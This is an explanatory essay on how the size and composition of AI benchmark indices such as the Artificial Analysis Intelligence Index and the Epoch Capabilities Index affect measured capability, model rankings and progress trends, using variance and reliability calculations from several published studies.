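# How the number of benchmarks in an index affects measured AI capability and its trend

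## What a benchmark aggregate is and what makes its score move

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that gives each model one score. A single benchmark covers only a small part of what people use language models for, so several organisations run suites of benchmarks and combine each model's results into one number, called an index or aggregate. Readers use an index to judge which model is ahead and how fast the best models are improving. Both judgements depend on which benchmarks the evaluator included, and on how many.

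Revising an index can reverse the order of two models, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both from September 2026. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, with Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. Within days the company replaced two benchmarks that together carried 15% of the weight, and it reported a tie at 53 points on the new version, 4.3. A larger overhaul, version 5.0, followed in late October. Astra has 57 points on that version and Fable 5.1 has 49, according to the table in which Google DeepMind compares its Gemini 4 models with their rivals.

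The list of benchmarks had changed, but neither model had, as far as the component scores show. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, Astra has 59.1% and Fable 5.1 has 52.0% in both the September results and Google DeepMind's table. Version 5.0 gives 15% of its weight to the newly added Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Astra leads by 20 percentage points (63.3% against 43.3%), which alone accounts for 3 of the 8 points between the two models. Version 5.0 also leaves out SciCode, a coding benchmark on which Fable 5.1 had beaten Astra. Some benchmarks were regraded or rescaled at the same time, so the new list may not account for every point.

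When two models are a few points apart on an index, the gap might disappear if the same tests were run again or if the index used another reasonable set of tests. An evaluator can resolve the first uncertainty by running the same tests more times, but those runs don't show how large the gap would be on a different suite.

### From many scores to one number

The simplest index is a mean of the benchmark scores, weighted or unweighted. An evaluator can instead rank the models on each benchmark and average the ranks, which discards the size of the gaps between scores. A fitted capability scale jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, usually with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing.

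Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted mean. It sorts the benchmarks into knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and gives each category a quarter of the weight. The best-known fitted scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research institute. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

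The level of a mean of percentages depends just as much on the suite, even though it looks more tangible. When version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index replaced version 3.0 in January 2026, the best score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. The score fell because the tests were harder, not because any model had got worse.

Evaluators keep making their tests harder because of saturation, which occurs when the best models score so near a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch's curves of expected benchmark score against ECI flatten near 0% and 100%, so models of quite different ability end up with almost the same score. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a long-serving science benchmark, from version 4.2, citing saturation. An evaluator who wants a stable index therefore can't freeze the suite for long, because the scores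 would stay very steady but no longer separate the leading models after a year or two.

Analysts measure progress over time by drawing a frontier trend, a line through the index scores of models that set a new record when they were released. New records come at irregular intervals. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the record on the ECI for about a year after March 2023, while the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A frontier trend therefore depends on relatively few models, and an error in any one of their scores can change it.

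### Four sources of variation

An index score can move for four reasons while the model itself stays the same.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and the resulting spread in scores is called run-to-run variance. The score also depends on the sample of questions, since the people who wrote 200 physics problems could have written 200 others of the same kind. The benchmarks are a sample too, and composition variance is how much the index would change if the evaluator had picked other reasonable ones. Finally, the score depends on the test settings, which include the prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort (how much the model may think before it answers) and the scaffold (the software that lets a model act in several steps and see the results).

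Repeating a test measures only the randomness in a model's answers. Epoch AI runs most models through GPQA Diamond 16 times, far more than most evaluators do. The benchmark has 198 questions, on which experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.55 ± 0.03 over its 16 runs.

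If Epoch's 0.03 is one standard error (the typical distance between a measured mean and the true one), as in its charts, nearly all of that error must come from the choice of questions. In the worst case for randomness, the model has a 55% chance on every question. A single pass over 198 questions would then have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, the square root of 0.55 × 0.45 / 198, and averaging sixteen passes would divide that by four, to 0.9 points. A real model is more consistent than this on most questions, so its error from randomness should be even further below the 3 points Epoch reports. A different set of 198 questions would have given a somewhat different mean, and a hundred more runs on the old set would barely narrow the interval.

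An evaluator can use the standard error to estimate how much a model's mean score depends on which questions happened to be in the set, without writing new ones. The standard error is larger when the model's results vary more from question to question. This estimate assumes that the questions are a fair sample of some larger pool.

The interval doesn't account for differences in test settings. Anthropic had claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten points and more than three standard errors above Epoch's mean. Epoch attributes the difference to settings, and adds that those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature (the parameter that controls how random the answers are), so nobody can tell exactly which setting caused it. All 16 of Epoch's runs used one prompt format and the default temperature, so they measure performance only under those conditions.

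Settings have become harder to hold constant as tests have moved from multiple-choice questions to long tasks. Version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index replaced version 4.2's Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0, which had new tasks and a different scaffold, so a model's new score mixes the effects of both. Evaluators also have to decide how to handle safety filters. When a filter flagged a request to Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, the model refused, and the evaluator could either fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators disagreed, with some trying to measure Fable 5 alone and others the service a customer would get. The Intelligence Index used the fallback on roughly 8% of tasks, enough to matter when the leading models are a point or two apart.

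One can see how the choice of benchmarks affects an index only by changing the suite or its weights and recomputing the index. Artificial Analysis does something close to this in its indices for professional fields such as law and finance, which weight a set of capabilities by how often each one appears in the field's real tasks. In its early November 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked second for economics and seventh for healthcare, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in all six fields displayed. So some leads remain when the weights change, but one can't tell which from the headline score.

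### Stability of a score, a ranking and a trend

People who call an index stable may mean that its scores, its ranking or its trend would come out the same again. One of these can change while another stays the same, as happened in recent versions of the Intelligence Index.

A score is stable if the same model gets the same number again, and a ranking is stable if the models stay in the same order. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5 at 63 points in August and at 51 a month later, on version 4.3 of its index. Opus 5 still stayed ahead of the older Claude Fable 5, leading the index in August and beating Fable 5 by one point in September. A harder suite can lower scores without changing the ranking if it lowers every model's score by a similar amount.

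A much smaller change can reorder a ranking when the models are close together. The news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 ranked first on the ECI with a score of 161, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. Epoch refits the whole scale when new results arrive and warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. A shift of just over one point in either score could swap the two models, so the confidence interval that Epoch publishes with each ECI value is more informative than the rank.

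A trend is stable if the measured rate of progress stays the same. On version 4.2, GPT-6 Astra scored 4 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, a few days later, it scored 6 points above. OpenAI's latest measured gain had grown by half (in rounded points), but a check of rankings would have missed this because the order of the two models didn't change. Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounts for almost 2 of those 6 points, because Astra leads Sol by 19.2 percentage points there and the benchmark carries 10% of the weight. Someone who wants to know whether progress is speeding up needs the size of such gains to be stable, which neither repeatable scores nor a settled ranking guarantees.

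### How a repeatable suite can mislead

A suite can return nearly identical results on every run and still mislead because of what it contains or how it marks the answers. Epoch gives an example from GPQA Diamond, which offers four options per question, so blind guessing earns 25%. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, and two Mistral models averaged 15% and 13%. These models scored below chance because they failed to put their answers in the required format and the scoring rule gave them no credit. Repeating the test doesn't correct this kind of error.

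Contamination does the opposite and inflates scores. A model trained on the test questions may recall the answers, and repeating the test won't correct for that. Repetition doesn't fix gaps in coverage either. The Intelligence Index is mainly a text-based test in English, with other languages in a separate index, so excellent Swahili doesn't raise a model's score. The ECI is meant to measure ability that is useful across many tasks, and Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may receive a low value despite being very capable in its own domain.

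Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis, meaning no unit that always stands for the same amount of "better" the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of "hotter". Every curve then shows something related to capability, but its shape may depend as much on the measuring instrument as on the models. Epoch is more hopeful about its own scale. It says that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI, so a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. If Lewis is right, more runs and more benchmarks could make the curve very smooth without making its shape trustworthy. His view is probably too pessimistic about ranking models, which needs no unit, but it is a serious objection to claims about acceleration.

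### How large current indices are

Three numbers describe the size of a suite: the number of benchmarks (k), the number of questions in each (n) and the number of runs per question (r). Published indices differ greatly in k. The count for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI and dates from June 2026, so it may well have grown since. Anthropic computes its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), from both internal and external benchmarks, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

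| Index or suite | Method | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index v2.0 (Artificial Analysis) | Combined score | 3 benchmarks |
| Intelligence Index v5.0.1 (Artificial Analysis) | Weighted mean | 9 benchmarks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Fitted scale (IRT) | 41 benchmarks (June 2026) |
| Anthropic ECI | Fitted scale (IRT) | Public benchmarks plus many internal ones |
| METR's time-horizon suite | Length of task that a model completes half the time | 228 tasks, not an index of benchmarks |

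METR, a research organisation, times skilled humans on a set of tasks and uses those times to estimate how long a task an AI agent can complete. Its 228 is a number of tasks, so it should be compared with n, not k. The Intelligence Index is much larger by that measure, with 5,156 questions and tasks across its nine benchmarks.

That total somewhat overstates the index's effective size, because two benchmarks, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, supply 4,000 of the questions but carry only a quarter of the weight. The index gives another 10% of its weight to just 40 research-level physics problems from CritPt. Solving one of those problems on all five attempts adds a quarter of an index point, 75 times as much as a correct answer in the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience. In Google DeepMind's table, Gemini 4 Carbon scores two points higher than GPT-6 Astra on version 5.0, a gap that GPT-6 Astra could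 close by solving eight more of the physics problems on all five attempts.

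## Why averaging reduces variance, and where the reduction stops

With a larger suite, the two-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra would depend less on forty physics problems. Averaging over more benchmarks reduces errors that differ between benchmarks, but not errors that repeat on all of them, so how much more one could trust the gap depends on which kind of error is behind it.

### The variance of a mean

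Write a model's score on one benchmark as a sum of four parts:

score = g + s + b + e

Here g is the model's general capability, which the evaluator wants to measure. The term s is an error from the test conditions that raises or lowers the model's score on every benchmark in the suite. The term b is the model's particular strength or weakness on one benchmark, perhaps because its developer trained it on a lot of chemistry. The term e is noise from the randomness of the answers and the sample of questions. To keep the algebra simple, we assume that these terms are independent and that the evaluator has already adjusted for some benchmarks being harder than others.

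When the evaluator averages k scores, g and s stay as they are, since the same values appear in all k of them. The k values of b are independent, so their sum has k times the variance of one. Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves Var(b)/k, and the same goes for e. The error of the mean therefore has this variance:

Var(s) + (Var(b) + Var(e)) / k

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for s, 5 for b and 2 for e, which are made-up but not unreasonable values. A single benchmark then has an error variance of 1 + 25 + 4 = 30 and a standard error of 5.5 points. With ten benchmarks, the variance falls to 1 + (25 + 4)/10 = 3.9 and the standard error to 2.0 points.

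| Benchmarks (k) | Error of the mean | Part due to noise (e) alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 0 |

Increasing the number of benchmarks from 1 to 4 reduces the error by 2.6 points, while increasing it from 10 to 40 reduces the error by only 0.7. The error never falls below 1 point, because adding benchmarks doesn't reduce s.

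Repeatability is a poor guide to the index's uncertainty, as the noise column shows. If an evaluator reran the ten-benchmark suite many times, the index would scatter by at most 0.6 points, and by less if some of the noise comes from the questions, which stay the same. An error bar based on those reruns would be less than a third as long as it should be. With forty benchmarks it would be about a quarter of the correct length, so reruns understate the uncertainty more as the suite grows.

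If two models' errors are independent, the error in the gap between their scores is √2 times the error in either score. With ten benchmarks, a gap would have to reach about 5.5 points to be significant at the 5% level, and with forty, still 3.6. An error that affects every model equally, such as one from a harsh grader, cancels out of the comparison, so s should include only errors that differ between models here.

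The results above assume equal weights. For a weighted mean, k in the formula becomes 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one of ten benchmarks carries 40% of the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the ten reduce the error only as much as five equally weighted benchmarks would.

Whether b counts as error depends on what the index is for. If a model really is good at chemistry, its high chemistry score is correct, and someone who cares about precisely these nine benchmarks can ignore b. But most people read an index as a measure of general capability, and for them b is usually the largest part of the error. The same ambiguity exists inside a single benchmark. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance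 on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. NIST recommends that evaluators state which of the two they mean.

### Errors that benchmarks share

The limit comes from s, and one possible source of s is a scaffold shared by all the benchmarks. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a prompt among several calls to the model and merges the results, usually losing the multiple-choice options in the process. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. If an evaluator ran a whole suite through a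 scaffold that treated two models this differently on most benchmarks, adding benchmarks would make the comparison more precise but still wrong. Most scaffolds probably distort scores less, since the other two moved the average over models and benchmarks by less than a point.

A shared effort setting can do the same if it suits one model better than another. Epoch AI uses an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that normally come before a user's question) for the benchmarks it runs itself. This is a sensible way to make scores comparable, but if a model does badly without a system prompt, all of those benchmarks will underrate it. Including results from evaluators that use other settings dilutes that error but makes the scores harder to compare.

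Training aimed at one test format also creates a shared error. A developer who drills a model on multiple-choice questions raises its scores wherever a suite uses them, and a model that can't follow an answer format, like the ones that scored below chance on GPQA Diamond, loses points wherever that format appears. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. The open-ended version gave higher scores on sycophancy and on BBQ, a test of social bias, but lower ones on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. So the error from format can partly cancel in a mixed suite. (The two versions also had different graders, so some of the gap may come from the grading.)

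Contamination is harder to average out because it nearly always raises scores. Epoch warns that developers have fine-tuned many models on mathematical content that may overlap with MATH Level 5, one of its mathematics benchmarks. Training data that contains one public benchmark probably contains others too, and the model's scores then rise on all of them.

Two or three benchmarks in a suite can also share an error that the others don't have, because they test similar things. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) describes a suite of 12 benchmarks in which two test pointing (marking a place in an image) and one tests spatial reasoning about video. A plain average gives pointing twice the weight of spatial reasoning about video, though nobody decided that it was twice as important.

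Such an overlap can make an index worse. With the same made-up numbers, an index of nine distinct benchmarks has an error of 2.05 points. Adding a tenth that tests the same skill as the ninth, so that b is identical on both, reduces the noise a little but counts that skill twice, and the error rises to 2.10 points. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a paper on tools for analysing language models, notes that redundancy can be desirable because it reduces evaluation variance. In this example, the tenth benchmark would lower the error if the noise on each benchmark were above roughly 4.5 points instead of 2, which is plausible for benchmarks with only a hundred or so questions.

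### The effective number of benchmarks

The same limit can be written with a correlation. Let ρ be the error correlation, i.e. the share of a single benchmark's error variance that comes from s. Averaging k benchmarks then reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many benchmarks with fully independent errors:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of benchmarks, and it cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the example above, ρ is 1/30, so ten benchmarks count as 7.7 and forty count as 17.

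A seemingly modest error correlation of ρ = 0.2 limits the benefit of averaging much more. Ten benchmarks are then equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, forty are equivalent to 4.5, and no number is equivalent to more than 5. If a single benchmark still has an error of 5.5 points, the mean of ten has an error of 2.9 points, no better than the mean of four in the first example. Going from ten to forty reduces the error by only another 0.3 points.

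I am not claiming that 0.2 is the right value for any actual index, but the same kind of correlation can be estimated for related questions within a single benchmark. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined MGSM, which consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 percentage points when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent, and 1.62 after allowing for a model's tendency to get the same problem right or wrong in several languages. The variance is about 3.5 times as large, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones, and ten translations of one problem give less than three separate problems would. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.28. Translations of one problem are an extreme case of overlap, so I hope the errors of separate benchmarks are less correlated.

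### Score correlation and reliability

So far correlation has been bad news, but a correlation between *scores* is mostly good news. If the models that do well on coding also do well on science, then there is something general to measure, and each benchmark carries information about it. Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to work out how reliable a test becomes when they combine k parts:

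reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two benchmarks' scores, not between their errors. Reliability is the share of the variance in index scores across models that comes from real differences rather than error, so an index with no error has a reliability of 1.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category (such as mathematics or coding), 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.73 overall. Putting 0.68 into the formula gives a reliability of 0.89 with four benchmarks and 0.96 with ten. These reliabilities are only illustrative, because the formula assumes Pearson correlations that are the same for every pair, and some of Epoch's pairs share as few as five models. But they explain why a fairly small index can rank a wide range of models well.

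High correlations between benchmark scores can look like a defect if an index is meant to measure many different abilities. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks. The paper calculated an "effective dimensionality", which for six benchmarks ranges from 1, if they all rank models the same way, to 6, if they measure unrelated and equally important things. The leaderboard's effective dimensionality was 1.7. Two of its benchmarks, BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), had a rank correlation of 0.96. Sha and Zhao conclude that the leaderboard averages nearly redundant signals.

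The dimensionality of 1.7 counts independent signals, whereas the effective number of benchmarks in the previous section counts independent errors. If all six benchmarks correlated equally with one another, a dimensionality of 1.7 would correspond to a score correlation of about 0.7 and a Spearman-Brown reliability of 0.94. The leaderboard measures separate abilities poorly but may measure a general ability well. Sha and Zhao's criticism applies to readers who treat the six scores as six separate pieces of evidence.

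Observed score correlations reflect s as well as g, because both terms are present in every one of a model's scores. Suppose the standard deviation of capability across models is 7.8 points, which together with the errors in the first example gives a score correlation of 0.68. If the total error of each benchmark stays the same but a fifth of the error variance is shared, the error correlation is 0.2 and the score correlation rises to 0.74. The Spearman-Brown reliability of ten benchmarks then rises from 0.96 to 0.97, but the true reliability falls from 0.94 to 0.88.

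A suite in which every benchmark misjudges the same models in the same way will look more reliable than a better suite. As far as I can see, no analysis of the score table alone can separate this shared error from real differences in capability. The evaluator has to change something that might cause the error, for instance by running the suite with another scaffold or writing questions that no model can have seen, and then check which models' scores change.

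### Correlations among models of similar ability

Correlations between benchmark scores also depend on which models are included. Epoch points out that METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test will put models that far apart in the same order, so METR's results correlate strongly with those of other benchmarks. Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark in the collection, covers only models released since December 2024, and their rankings can differ more from one benchmark to another. Statisticians use the term "restriction of range" for this drop in correlation when the same tests are applied to a narrower group.

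The example shows how large the effect can be. Comparing only models near the frontier reduces the standard deviation of capability from 7.8 points to 2.5. With the original errors of 1, 5 and 2 points, the score correlation then drops from 0.68 to 0.2. The table gives the Spearman-Brown reliability at that correlation and at Epoch's two medians.

| Score correlation | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
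| 0.79 (Epoch, same category) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.68 (Epoch, different categories) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 (similar models, illustrative) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

If capabilities and errors are roughly normal, an index with a reliability of 0.96 puts about 7% of pairs of models in the wrong order. At 0.71, the figure is about 18%. The bottom row still overstates reliability because it counts s as signal. If s is not counted as signal, reliability is 0.62 with ten benchmarks and 0.78 with forty, and it can't rise above 0.86 however many are added.

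A reliability estimate calculated from every model since 2019 will be far too high for comparisons among this month's top five. The best argument for large suites is that they help distinguish models that are close together, even though using forty benchmarks adds almost nothing when comparing GPT-2 with Claude Opus 4.5.

The problem can be worse with real benchmarks than in the example. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, had a rank correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known ones. They attribute the reversal largely to the subset's different mix of model sizes, but the correlation stayed negative after they controlled for size, which suggests that selection or training style also plays a part. They prove that when two benchmarks have a correlation of −0.64, no average of them with positive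 weights can correlate above 0.42 with both. The Spearman-Brown formula is of little use here because the two tests don't share a quantity that averaging could measure more reliably. By contrast, BBH and MMLU-Pro had a correlation of at least 0.88 in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao examined.

Gringras directly estimated the reliability of a composite of the four safety benchmarks, using six models that were all near the frontier. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. If the true reliability is 0.25, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.5 for twelve benchmarks, and reaching 0.9 would take more than a hundred. If it is 0.88, twelve benchmarks would give 0.96. Six models are too few to tell these cases apart. Safety scores may also have less in common than capability scores do, so I wouldn't apply the estimate to a capability index. But the wide interval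 does show that testing a handful of similar models reveals little about a composite's reliability.

### Error bars for aggregate scores

Most recent work on error bars concerns single benchmarks, and the usual starting point is Miller's paper from Anthropic. He recommends reporting a standard error with every score, corrected for related questions like those in MGSM, and asking each question several times, up to a point. In his worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. Unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because repetition doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Similarly, s limits how much adding benchmarks can reduce variance.

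He advises comparing two models by subtracting their scores question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the error from the choice of questions cancels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested this on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the scores of two typical models have to differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different in an unpaired test. With paired questions and repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough.

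Wang also found that in paired comparisons, the randomness of the answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. The choice of questions mattered more in the GPQA Diamond example, but that example measured the error in a single model's score after 16 runs. Comparing two models on the same questions helps cancel out the effect of question difficulty, so extra runs are more valuable for such comparisons than for scoring one model.

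Wang warns that a plain average of MMLU, which has around 10,000 questions, and HumanEval is likely to be worse than MMLU alone. This is correct for noise. At 50% accuracy, MMLU has a standard error of about 0.5 points and HumanEval about 3.9, so their average has a standard error of 2.0, four times that of MMLU alone. But if s and b again have standard deviations of 1 and 5 points, MMLU alone measures general capability with an error of 5.1 points, and the average with an error of 4.2. I think the noisy benchmark is worth including in that case, because a second kind of test removes more error than it adds. Wang partly allows for this, noting that weighting every question equally is less valid when benchmarks capture different abilities.

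He proposes dividing the difference between two models on each benchmark by its standard error, which gives a z-score, and then combining the z-scores. This keeps a noisy benchmark from dominating. But a combined z-score measures the evidence that one model is better, not how much better it is. A tiny lead on a huge benchmark can produce a large z-score, so the method suits head-to-head comparisons but not charts of progress.

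Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) come closest to giving a procedure for calculating the uncertainty of an aggregate score, in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They note that if scores on different tasks correlate positively, an error bar that assumes independence is too short. Their simplest method is the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new set of questions at random from each task's existing ones, allowing repeats, recalculates the aggregate, and does this many times to see how much it varies. To compare two models, they suggest calculating an interval for the difference directly, since the models' separate 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.

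Their alternative is a Bayesian hierarchical model, which can include correlations between tasks and pull erratic results from small tasks towards more plausible values. In a simulated comparison on three tasks, it detected a true difference between two AI models that the bootstrap missed. I don't find this example very convincing, because the prior assumptions put the better model at about 52.5% and the other at 50%, with as much weight as 4,000 questions per task. The analyst had therefore largely assumed the difference in advance.

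Longjohn and colleagues applied both methods to VTAB, an image benchmark with 19 tasks. The bootstrap intervals for the leading models extended at most 0.3 points either side of the mean. The two best models scored 68.0 and 67.6, and neither method could distinguish between them. When the researchers rescaled each task's scores by the range between its lowest and highest observed scores, the two models swapped ranks.

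The short error bars come from resampling images within the 19 tasks while keeping the tasks fixed, so they cover part of e but not b or s. The sixth-place model had an interval of just 60.3 to 60.6, yet it ranked first when the researchers gave most of the weight to tasks about scene structure, such as estimating how far away an object is.

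## What happens to rankings when benchmarks are added or removed

Removing a benchmark reduces its weight to zero, which is an extreme form of the reweighting that moved VTAB's sixth-place model to first. To test how much a ranking depends on which benchmarks are included, researchers rank the models on random subsets of a suite and compare each ranking with the one from the full suite. If most five-benchmark subsets of a twenty-benchmark suite order the models much as the full suite does, the choice of benchmarks has little effect on the ranking of those models.

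### Measuring agreement between rankings

Spearman's rank correlation starts from d, the number of places between a model's positions in two rankings. For m models without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m(m² − 1))

Kendall's rank correlation uses pairs of models instead. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both statistics are 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

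With five models, swapping the top two gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9 and a Kendall correlation of 0.8. Moving the last model to the top gives a Spearman correlation of 0 and a Kendall correlation of 0.2. Spearman's is lower because its formula squares the four-place jump. Kendall's is easier to interpret, since a value of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order. Neither measure gives extra weight to the top places. Among ten models, swapping first and second leaves Spearman's correlation at 0.99, though that swap may be all a leaderboard reader cares about.

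A subset's agreement with the full suite also overstates its agreement with new benchmarks, because the full suite includes the subset. If scores on 22 benchmarks were uncorrelated, the overall ranking would be meaningless. The mean score on any five would still have an expected correlation of about √(5/22), or 0.48, with the mean on all 22, but zero with the mean on 22 new uncorrelated benchmarks.

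The gap is smaller when the benchmarks measure something in common, but it doesn't disappear. If scores on any two benchmarks correlate at 0.2, the value used above for models of similar ability, the mean of five benchmarks correlates at 0.81 with the mean of the full 22 and at 0.69 with the mean of 22 new ones. The full suite correlates perfectly with itself, but would correlate at only 0.85 with a new suite of the same size and kind. A curve that climbs towards 1 as the subsets grow therefore does so partly because the subsets are drawn from the suite they are compared with.

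### A full curve from brain-signal classification

Mäkelä and Ruotsalo (2026), in *fNIRSAtlas*, report an experiment with subsets of 2 to 22 benchmarks. The ten models are classifiers, most of them small neural networks, rather than frontier language models. They are used to identify from a person's brain signals whether, for example, the person is tapping their left or right hand. The signals come from functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to measure blood oxygen in the outer brain. Each of the 22 classification tasks has its own recordings and score, so each counts as one benchmark here.

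For each subset size, the researchers used every possible subset if there were at most 1,000, and otherwise 1,000 random ones. They ranked the classifiers by their average rank across the tasks in each subset. With 5 tasks, the median Spearman correlation with the full ranking was 0.92, and the middle 95% of correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. For ten models, a correlation of 0.92 means a model is typically about one place away from its position in the full ranking, and 0.67 means more than two places.

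fNIRSAtlas includes all five tasks from BenchNIRS, an earlier benchmark in the same field. The ranking on those five tasks correlated at 0.78 with the full ranking, well below the median correlation for random sets of five.

The number of tasks made a larger difference to how many classifiers the researchers could tell apart. Ten models form 45 pairs. With 5 tasks, the median number of significantly different pairs was 2, and with all 22 tasks it was 15. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo used the Nemenyi test, which calls two models different if their average ranks are further apart than a critical difference:

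3.16 × √(m(m + 1) / 6k)

The test's constant for ten models at the 5% level is 3.16. With 5 tasks, the average ranks of two models must differ by 6.1 places, out of a possible 9, for the difference to be significant. With 22 tasks, they must differ by 2.9 places. Detecting a difference of one place would take more than 180 tasks. A ranking can therefore look settled before the data support most of the comparisons in it. Even on the full suite, two-thirds of the pairs remained unresolved.

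Repeating the evaluation helped much less than adding tasks. Training and testing the classifiers once on all 22 tasks produced about 12 significant pairs. Averaging over three repetitions with new random splits of the data raised this to nearly 15, and two more repetitions added almost nothing.

Some of the 22 tasks come from the same data collection, so treating them as independent could overstate the evidence. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo therefore averaged the tasks within each of the 19 collections and repeated the tests. Two of the 45 verdicts changed, and the group of leading classifiers stayed the same. The overlap had little effect here, but it could matter more for language-model benchmarks, because one evaluator often runs many of them with the same software, while these collections mostly come from different laboratories with different equipment.

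### When more tasks stop helping

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each source of variation contributes to a ranking of AI agents, then calculates the effect of adding tasks or benchmarks. Its main data are 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks, taken from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The attempts involve 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and each attempt succeeds or fails. A language model with two reasoning-effort settings counts as two models.

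The researchers used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that separates the variance of interest from several kinds of error. They modelled the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The table leaves out effects that are the same for every model, since these don't change a ranking. Each variance is the square of a standard deviation that Hardy and colleagues estimated, except for the remainder, which their statistical model fixes.

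| Source of differences between models | Variance | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| General strength of the model | 0.608 | Nothing; this is the signal |
| Extra strength on one benchmark | 0.270 | More benchmarks |
| Extra strength with one scaffold | 0.130 | More scaffolds |
| Extra strength with one scaffold on one benchmark | 0.303 | More of either |
| Extra strength on one task | 0.774 | More tasks |
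| Remainder, including chance | 3.290 | More attempts on different tasks or scaffolds |

Reliability is the signal divided by the signal plus the error. With k benchmarks, n tasks in each and a scaffolds, the error is

0.270/k + 0.130/a + 0.303/(ka) + 0.774/(kn) + 3.290/(kna)

Only the last two terms shrink as n grows. For one benchmark and one scaffold, they add up to 0.41 with 10 tasks and 0.04 with 100, while the other terms stay at 0.70. Reliability rises from 0.35 to 0.45 over the same range, and an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.46.

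Hardy and colleagues also analysed each benchmark separately. A model's strength on that benchmark then counts as signal, so the limit comes from the scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability of model ranking | With unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
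| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
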